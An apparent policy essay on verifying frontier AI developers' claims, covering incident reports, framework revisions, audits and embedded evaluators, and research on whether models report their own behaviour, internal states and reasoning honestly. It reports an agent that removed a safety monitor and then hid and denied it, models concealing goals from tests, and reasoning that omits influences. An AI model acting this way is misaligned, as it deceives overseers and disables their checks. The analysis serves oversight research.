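GovAI also suggests piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. California's lawsuit strengthened the case for them, because part of the state's evidence was a number that OpenAI had supplied. Other developers' lawyers may now advise them to count less carefully or disclose less.

The European Commission has tried to reassure companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. A firmer assurance would prevent a regulator from using a prompt report as evidence for a fine, but still allow it to use logs and testimony obtained in other ways. Victims should keep their right to compensation, because a developer shouldn't be able to cancel someone else's claim by reporting an incident to the state.

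Like leniency, a safe harbour can't make up for a delayed launch or lost customers. It would therefore help most with near misses, which developers have little reason to hide once they no longer fear a fine.

### Cost and confidentiality

The burden of reporting an incident is a weak objection to the three state laws. They apply only to developers that can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the report needs only a date and a few sentences. The EU's code requires much more, but it spreads the work over several reports. The burden becomes a more serious objection if regulators want full explanations within 72 hours, when the engineers who could write them are still trying to stop the attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report after the company has dealt with the incident. They would require a rapid response only for the most severe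 cases.

Developers have better grounds to worry about confidentiality. A detailed report might describe an unfixed weakness in a company's defences or reveal how it trains its models, and a state agency that collected such reports would attract hackers. The states have therefore limited who can see the reports, which protects companies well but also prevents outside experts from spotting errors. Arnold and Llerena note that much of the early analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, who could contribute only because the basic facts were public.

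Illinois's bill expressly allows officials to share incident reports with the federal government, but it gives no such permission for the quarterly summaries of internal risks. New York allows officials to share both. Arnold and Llerena consider the Illinois restriction a mistake because the summaries may contain the earliest signs of a danger to national security, which a state emergency agency can do little about.

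Delaying publication could address most of the concern about revealing secrets. The agency would receive the technical details immediately. Once the developer had repaired the weakness, it would publish what happened, when, and to whom. The victim needs a warning sooner, while it can still change its passwords and preserve its own logs, which may later be the only evidence that doesn't come from the developer.

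## AI developers' claims about their models and safeguards

An incident report describes a single event, but developers also make claims that stand until withdrawn. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report explains how dangerous the developer thinks its models are, and why. A safety framework is the developer's policy on which risks to measure and what to do when a model reaches a threshold.

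AI developers used to publish safety frameworks by choice, but some rules now depend on them. California requires large developers to publish a framework, and the EU's code of practice requires signatories to keep one and send each update to the AI Office. Officials and auditors then judge a developer partly by what it has said about itself.

### What an outsider can check

If a developer says its model solves 70% of the problems in a public test, anyone who can use the model can check by running the test again. Other claims describe what happened inside the company, and only its records can confirm them. A few, such as the claim that a model has no hidden goal, can't be settled by any existing record or test.

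*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* mentions several claims that Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models. Five of them follow, roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Anthropic's claim | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| The model's scores on benchmarks | The model and the same test settings |
| A large jump in its cybersecurity abilities | The model, its predecessors, and tests hard enough to separate them |
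| Staff used it widely in the later stages of its development | Usage logs |
| Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment stress-testing before wide internal use | Dated records of the tests and of the decision |
| Staff were on average four times as productive with it | The data behind the figure, and an experiment to see whether it was right |

A claim's place in this order can change. Anthropic published the benchmark results before it released the model, so at first outsiders had to take even the top row on trust. The records in the fourth row could show that the testing took 24 hours, but not that the testers looked for the right things. The last row compares what staff achieved with what they would have achieved without the model, and no log can show what they would have achieved without it. If the figure comes from the staff's own estimates, the developer's self-report is itself based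 on self-reports.

Releasing a model does little to help outsiders check a claim about it if the claim is too vague to test. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, all of which anyone can download and run. All but two had a model card, which is like a system card but shorter, and 376 had some specific information about safety. But in the safety sections, developers often wrote only that the model might produce harmful content. They didn't describe how they had tested it or when its safeguards failed, so outsiders couldn't repeat the tests even with the model and enough time and computing power. The more popular models were no better documented than the less popular ones, so demand from users doesn't seem to fix the problem.

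### Claims that no test can settle

The usual way to test a model is to give it tasks and watch what it does. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that lawmakers are relying on such tests for claims the tests can't support. A model that hides a goal whenever it is tested will produce the same results as one without a hidden goal, so more tests of the same kind won't distinguish them.

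A clean test result is weaker evidence that a model has no hidden goal if the model can recognise tests. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If testing would reveal such a goal half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If the model usually recognises tests and would reveal the goal only 2% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 9.8%, which is hardly worth the cost of the tests. The official can't tell from the clean result which case applies.

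Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a model has a certain ability or for putting limits on its bias, but not for showing that something dangerous is absent. They reviewed 21 laws, agreements and policies, and examined seven closely. Each of the seven involved at least one type of claim that independent checkers could not get the access to verify. Seth and Sankarapu rated California's law worse than the EU's because some of the claims California's relies on can be checked only with a kind of access that outsiders rarely get.

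Looking inside the model may help. A linear probe is a simple statistical test that looks for a pattern in the numbers a model computes while it works. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. How many of the flagged answers are actually deceptive depends on how common deception is. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then among 100,000 answers a probe that catches 95% will flag 95 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged answers will be deceptive.

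Researchers also have to know what deception looks like inside a model before they can build a probe for it, and a kind nobody has seen may look different. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods aren't mature enough to close the gap. They want laws to limit reliance on behavioural tests, and they want developers to let outside evaluators run probes and compare models before and after training. This seems sensible, although for now developers would still be unable to demonstrate that a model has no hidden goal, even if they believe it.

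### Frameworks that change without notice

Anyone can read the commitments in a developer's safety framework, but the developer can rewrite them, and a reader who relies on the developer's summary of the changes may not notice that some have been removed.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often AI developers change commitments in their frameworks without disclosing the change. Twelve developers have published frameworks since the 2024 Seoul summit. Zhu collected every public version that could still be found, along with each company's statements about its revisions, and tracked 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, who had to carry it out, or what the developer would disclose. For each material change, Zhu assessed whether someone who read only the developer's own account would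 learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

The developer had published an account for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The other four were all by xAI, which published no accounts.

| What the developer's account revealed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment, or its group, and the direction of the change | 140 | 36% |
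| The commitment or its group, but not how it had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Developers left out 30% of the changes entirely, or 64% if vague mentions don't count as disclosure. Many of the vague mentions were general remarks. For instance, developers wrote that requirements had become less prescriptive but didn't specify which ones.

Leaving aside newly added commitments, 75% of the material changes to the frameworks weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the stricter measure, developers failed to disclose 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

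Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research from its 2020–2024 pace. The next version dropped both the number and the dates and referred only to historical rates, though the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Without a number, it is hard to show that a developer has crossed the threshold. When Anthropic made its largest revision, it explained at length why it was loosening commitments that had applied regardless of what competitors did, but it didn't mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

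The best remedy was a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest. Zhu traced one of those revisions in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted two. Longer summaries didn't seem to help much. Summaries with more separate items did somewhat better, but eight revisions are too few to be sure.

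None of this shows that anyone meant to mislead. People who write a summary may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments. That doesn't explain why the changes that weakened commitments were less visible than the others, but enthusiasm might, since staff who have just built a new safeguard will want to talk about it.

The figures also depend on fine judgements. Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and for all the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. The models agreed well on whether a change was material but much less well on whether an account had disclosed it clearly or only vaguely. Counting each section of a framework once, instead of each commitment, lowers the stricter figure from 64% to 49%. The 30% and 64% are therefore rough, but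 the finding that most changes weakened the frameworks held up when other models repeated part of the coding.

Readers can usually check an unannounced revision, with some effort, by comparing the old and new versions. They can't do this if the old text has disappeared. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework and has withdrawn three earlier versions of it, so readers can see what the company says it changed but can't confirm it.

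California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's code calls for a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. A developer can satisfy either rule with a few general sentences. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. This would take little effort, since a computer can produce a redline in seconds, and it would replace a vague summary with a statement that a reader could prove wrong.

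### Whether developers have reason to lie

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that, because written claims leave a record, developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports. It also acknowledges that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check its reports. For some kinds of claim, one of these points must matter more than the other.

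California law forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Some exception for honest errors is necessary because developers would otherwise be safest saying as little as possible. The exception covers a claim only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. A developer that has barely tested its model, and so sincerely believes it is safe, may have acted in good faith, but the state can argue that its claim wasn't reasonable.

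How well the ban deters false claims depends on what the developer claims. If it says that it spent 24 hours on alignment tests when it spent two, its records will contradict it, several employees will know, and it will struggle to argue that it acted in good faith. If it says that its safeguards are strong enough, its lawyers can find experts who would have agreed at the time. If it says that its model has no hidden goal, contrary evidence may never appear, and almost any sincere claim might pass as reasonable because there is no accepted way to check.

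Suppose a false claim about safeguards brings a launch forward by one day, worth $2 million to the developer. There is a 20% chance that contrary evidence comes out. If it does, a court has a 70% chance of finding the claim materially false, and then a 50% chance of rejecting the good-faith defence. The chance of a penalty is therefore 7%, and with a maximum of $1 million per violation, the expected fine is at most $70,000. For ten such violations, the expected total is at most $700,000, which is still less than the $2 million gained.

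Losing customers and investors could matter more. If a scandal would cost the developer $100 million and the evidence had a 20% chance of coming out, the expected loss would be $20 million. The argument that developers have weak incentives to mislead therefore depends mostly on the damage to their business and the chance that the truth emerges.

The argument is fairly convincing for claims about events that many employees witnessed, but it fails for claims about what a model would do in untested circumstances, because there is nothing to compare those claims with. A developer worried about liability also has an easier option than lying, which is to write that it applies "appropriate" safeguards and tests models "regularly". These statements are too vague for anyone to prove false.

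### What an audit adds

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would interview staff and have deep access to confidential information, including the inner workings of models, training processes and management decisions. They would examine the whole company, since a model can do harm inside it without ever being released.

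Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors have more access, rely less on the company's word and get a broader view of its risks. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say that neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, an auditor can catch many false claims, but a developer determined to deceive may still succeed.

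Some outside reviews have used more than public documents. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, all of which came from Anthropic. Such evidence can expose a contradiction, such as one between an interview and a document, but it can't reveal a document that the company didn't mention.

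Testing a safeguard directly reduces the need to trust the developer's claims about it. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks of using such models in-house.

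An accurate audit can also become misleading within weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each conclusion should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when one of them changes. An audit could say, for example, that its findings apply only while a certain monitor covers all internal agents. If the developer switched the monitor off, it would have to tell someone, and that notice would be another self-report unless a computer sent it automatically.

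### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, therefore argued for evaluators who work inside the company with an employee's access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

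In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

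These terms followed a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks. It still gives other evaluators less freedom. Those on the lowest of its three tiers investigate narrow questions and need its permission to publish.

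OpenAI followed in November with agreements for a first phase of work by four groups, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The announcements by the two companies and their evaluators show how much of this work had begun and how much was still planned.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Progress when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess the company's risks | Access had begun, with results to be published |
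| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in the August risk report | Review under way, after a published pilot on the previous report |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Test models, including by attacking them | Early stage |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Find out whether models subvert their developer's controls | Four months of work and two reports planned |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitors | First assessment planned, second agreed only provisionally |
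| OpenAI | Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six-week pilot agreed |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings to be published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a useful, indirect way to check a developer's claims. Transluce staff will assess how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation, rather than directly checking the claims based on those tests.

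Apollo's task shows how much an evaluator with access can check. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo will assess four claims. One is that training did not reward models for subverting their developer. Apollo can look for evidence against this in training data and records, though OpenAI selects some of the material Apollo sees. Another is that demanding tests don't provoke subversion. Apollo can repeat and extend those tests, but a model that recognises them may behave well only because it is being tested.

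The third claim is that models haven't attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. Apollo will have access to the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but the most worrying attempt would be one the monitors missed. The fourth claim is that if a model were planning subversion, its reasoning would be detectable. Evaluators could train a model to misbehave and see whether the monitors detect it, but this would only test for plans the evaluators had thought of. Access makes all four claims easier to disprove, but it can't completely prove any of them.

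Critics say that OpenAI has given less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

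An employee who must first come to the company's attention is unlikely to mention an embarrassing fact. Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish a fact an employee does mention only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer says that OpenAI skipped a test and OpenAI refuses to confirm this, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. Readers would then have some reason for suspicion, as they do when a company withholds a certificate that it could easily publish, but they wouldn't know whether the missing fact was a skipped test or a harmless trade secret.

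An evaluator's right to describe the limits of its evaluation may be the most valuable part of the arrangement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential. For example, a report that an evaluator found no subversion would mislead readers if it omitted that the evaluator couldn't examine half of the internal use.

### What employees can reveal

Employees know which tests the company skipped and which results it left out, so they can expose false claims that an auditor wouldn't think to question. In the expected-penalty model, protecting them raises the probability of detection. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026) found that California's law protected certain employees who report problems, but New York's did not.

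A ban on false statements strengthens whistleblower protection. California protects safety staff who report a violation of the law as well as those who report a catastrophic danger. An engineer who knows that her company lied about a test in its framework report doesn't need to show that the lie created such a danger, because the false statement is itself a violation. She would find it harder to claim protection if the company had only been vague.

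The protection covers reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to outside evaluators. An incident at OpenAI suggests why this exclusion could matter. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account and says it remains committed to working with independent groups.

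Outsiders can't tell who is right, because only the company's decision-makers know their reasons for certain. Either way, other employees will say less if they believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by adding evaluators to the list of protected recipients, while still letting companies punish people who leak secrets to competitors.

A whistleblower's account is also a kind of self-report. She may have seen only part of the evidence or misunderstood it, and she may have a grudge against her manager. Her account is most useful when an investigator can use it to identify which record to request.

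### Proof that a test ran

Cryptography can replace some of this trust in people with trust in machines. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file changes the code, and nobody can realistically construct a different file with the same code. Zhu recorded a hash for every version of the safety frameworks, so anyone can check whether a copy is identical to the one in the study.

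Secure hardware can do something similar for a test. A protected part of a chip calculates the hashes of the model and the test program, then runs the test. It uses a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip to sign a statement, called an attestation, containing both hashes and the result. An outsider can verify the signature with the matching public key and so learn, without seeing the model, that this program ran on this model and gave this result.

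The outsider must still trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the chip. She also needs to know that the model with this hash is the one that customers or employees are using. The developer could have the chips that run the model every day sign statements too, so that the outsider could compare the hashes.

A genuine attestation can also be part of a misleading report. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a test that includes some randomness. If the developer runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is about 88%, and it can then publish only the attestation for a passing run. To prevent this, the developer could publish the number of runs and a hash of the test program in advance, and have the chip count the runs.

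Attestation by a chip is good evidence that a developer did not invent a result or test a different model, but it doesn't show that the test was a good one. A model that can hide a goal from an ordinary test can also hide it from one with a signed result, and the signature will then be valid for a pass. Determining whether the developer measured the right thing still requires an expert who is free to say if it didn't.

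### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Gujarat, auditors of industrial plants reported far more honestly when the plants no longer chose or paid them. AI developers usually choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but an unfavourable report could cost it much more than the evaluation fee. Goodfire's position is also delicate, for a different reason. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5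 billion and that Goodfire declined.

METR, which evaluates AI models, can rely on money from sources other than AI developers. In August 2026, it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. This removes one source of pressure, but developers still decide whether to give an evaluator access. A group whose whole purpose is to study the most advanced models has a lot to lose if developers stop inviting it back.

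The 2026 agreements leave the choice of outside evaluator to the developers. Each company that signed the White House accord in September promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and let an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) adds only that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. OpenAI presents its agreements with four outside groups as part of keeping its promise under the accord, but a company could also keep that promise by hiring a much less demanding evaluator.

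Unlike California and New York, Illinois has a law requiring large developers to undergo independent audits, but it isn't in force yet. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July that would require the largest developers to retain licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five such organisations. A certificate from one of them would strengthen a developer's position in court but would not give it immunity.

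Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest if developers typically choose and pay their auditors, as AI Frontiers expects. If five approved organisations competed for a few large clients, each would know that its clients could go elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and making people wait before they move between auditing and industry. A stronger remedy would be to assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, but this depends on having enough auditors. If only three groups can do the job and all of them hope to work with every developer, choosing among them at random won't make them much more independent.

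AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to demand evidence and to charge more when a developer can't provide it. This would work well for accidents that are common enough to price and small enough for an insurer to cover. But an insurer has no better way than anyone else to find out whether a model has a hidden goal. And if its policy pays out at most $1 billion, it has no more reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster than a $1 billion one.

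## What AI systems report about their own conduct

A regulator that wants to know whether a model broke its rules could also ask the model. AI agents already usually end a task with a summary of what they did, and a busy user may read nothing else. But the OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor left the removal out of its report and denied it when its user asked.

A false report like that can have two causes. The model may lack access to the fact and produce something plausible instead, or it may have access, but its training rewarded a different answer. Rewarding honesty doesn't help if the model lacks access, and better access doesn't help if training still rewards a false answer more.

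The evidence available to an AI agent and to anyone judging it depends on the question. The agent's commands usually stay in the text it is processing, so it can refer back to them, as can anyone with the log. But that text may not contain the reason the agent chose a command, or what it would do next week with more at stake. On those questions, a judge has little besides the model's word, so researchers have compared models' statements with facts the researchers measured or created.

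### Predicting its own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised a test that others still use. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second model, on the same information, to predict the first model's behaviour. If the first model has access to something inside itself that outsiders can't see, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second model does.

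*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that it did, but adds that the model might just have been simulating its own answer, much as a person can find out whether a joke makes her laugh by telling it to herself, without knowing how her sense of humour works.

Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to judge claims about how they would behave if something in a prompt were different. Both improved a lot, but neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model could after training on the same data, so an outsider could learn whatever they had learned.

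Blandfort and Pawar (2026) present the most discouraging evidence in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often models misbehaved in nine sets of tests, including giving in to pushback, misusing a tool and lying under pressure. They then asked the models to predict those rates.

| What the researchers asked | Correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| How the model itself would behave | 0.04 |
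| The same, after showing it the exact test items | 0.24 |
| How "capable AI agents in general" would behave, with the items shown | 0.28 |

Answers to the first question barely predicted behaviour, with a correlation close to 0, where 0 means no prediction and 1 means perfect prediction. Seeing the test items helped, but a question about AI agents in general worked just as well. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Self-knowledge specifically was not detectably better in larger, more advanced models.

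The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself, rather than about a generic agent in the same situation, was that the answers described less harmful behaviour. A regulator who wants a forecast should therefore ask what a capable AI agent would do, rather than what "you" would do.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found better results for explanations than Blandfort and Pawar found for forecasts. It tested whether a model's explanations of its own behavior helped other models predict what it would do. These explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of the advantage may come from access to the model's own written reasoning, but it also appeared in a family of models that doesn't write out its reasoning first.

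The two findings may be compatible, because explaining a particular answer is a different task from estimating how often one will lie under pressure. If so, a judge can learn something from a model's account of what it has just done, but very little from its assurances about what it would do.

### Detecting a planted state

Checking a model's account of its internal state requires already knowing what that state is. Lindsey (2026) met this requirement in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by creating the state himself.

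A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a Claude model's activations when a prompt asked about a word such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represents dust. He then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the dust pattern to its activations while it answered.

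A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and named it correctly. The model had to report the thought before using the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own output. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect anything. The injected patterns also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just becoming more agreeable.

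In one failure, Lindsey planted the pattern for "ocean", and the model denied detecting an injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Success also depended on the question. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the planted concept.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open models, Qwen and Llama. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injected thought in 54% of trials and Llama in 32%, counting only coherent answers. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 75% were "apple". These models seem able to detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it, and then guess what it is.

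Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen questions to which the answer was plainly no. At one setting, with a pattern planted, Qwen reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported an injected thought more often than that, so the planted pattern wasn't only producing random agreement. Still, the result is a good reason not to take every admission literally.

Singh and colleagues suspected that models were reacting to anything strange. They added trials in which they injected no concept and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with one. Two models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

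Singh and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that models monitor their own states in a strong sense. This matters less to regulators than to philosophers, because self-reports would be useful even without such monitoring if they flagged violations and little else. The practical problem for regulators is that these self-reports miss most violations and can't distinguish violations from harmless behavior.

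### Whether the model meant it

Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns intention, which distinguishes a lie from a mistake. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer as if the model had written it, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if he had also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activations before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intentional.

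This suggests that the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text. That is mildly encouraging, because a model that judged its intentions from the text alone would have no more access to them than an outsider. But Lindsey also got the model to claim an intention it had never formed. A judge who asks an agent whether it meant to mislead its user may therefore get an answer that has some connection to what happened inside the agent, but cannot tell how strong the connection is in that case.

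### Denials that training produced

A model's denial can also conflict with its activations. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which they had planted a concept but the model reported detecting nothing. They used the activations to estimate how strongly each layer favoured "yes" over "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials with nothing planted, but later layers suppressed this increase. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar pattern in other models. Traces of a planted concept weakened in the final layers, and the models denied detecting it by default.

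*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of the cause to training. A model that has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant claims to detect planted thoughts about as often when there are none as when there are. It learns to tell the difference in later training, from pairs of better and worse answers. That training also seems to make "no" its default answer.

To test this, the researchers weakened one model's general tendency to refuse requests. Its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

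If a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has planted a concept, a denial from the original model would lower that chance only to 47%, because the model usually denies it either way. A denial from the altered model would lower it to 28%. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts or feelings, perhaps so that users won't mistake them for people. This training may also make the models' denials about other internal states less informative.

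These experiments all use artificial states, and Lindsey warns that it is unclear how well the results carry over to normal use. Researchers can plant a concept such as dust in a model, but they don't yet know how to plant an ordinary motive for cheating on a test and then check whether the model reports it.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and developers use it to watch for misconduct. It is useful for this only if it includes what actually influenced the answer.

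Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models disclose what influences their answers by asking them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the model should have mentioned the hint in its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

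Young then ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. On average, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models, with no strong link to model size, and also varied with the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Share of changed answers where the reasoning acknowledged it |
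|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer | 70% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79% |

Models disclosed most often the hints that looked most like cheating. That is reassuring if the concern is cheating, but less so if the concern is a model that quietly follows an expert's opinion or its own earlier answer.

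DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies, and its score rose from 39% to 75%. The increase may not mean the model became more honest, because Young's hints were more explicit and therefore harder to use without mentioning. The score also depends on the grading method. Young's main grader was an AI model that looked for signs that the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which began by searching for key phrases, gave an average of 83% for the same answers. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper, compared three methods and got three different rates. A developer's claim that its model discloses its reasons 80% of the time therefore means little without a description of the hints and the grader.

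Young searched the models' reasoning and final answers for key phrases and found that about 88% of the reasoning acknowledged the hint, compared with 29% of the answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it to the user. They might also just be keeping their answers short, since a multiple-choice question doesn't ask for a list of influences. In either case, most users see only the final answer, so they will miss most of the acknowledgements.

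A judge learns more from reasoning that mentions nothing improper if the model usually acknowledges improper influences. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that an improper hint changed an answer, and that the model never mentions a hint that had no effect. Finding no mention lowers that chance to about 7% if the model acknowledges 70% of the hints that influence it, but only to about 16% if it acknowledges 25%.

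These tests may underestimate how useful written reasoning is for catching serious misconduct. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, but breaking into another company's computers takes many steps, and a model may need to write some of them out to keep track. Baker and colleagues, whose work Young cites, argue similarly that reasoning can be informative even if it is not a perfect record.

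Chen and colleagues also found that rewards can teach a model to do something without reporting it. When they trained models in settings where using a hint earned a higher score, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The training rewarded the answer and gave the models no reason to explain where it came from.

### Rewarding an honest second answer

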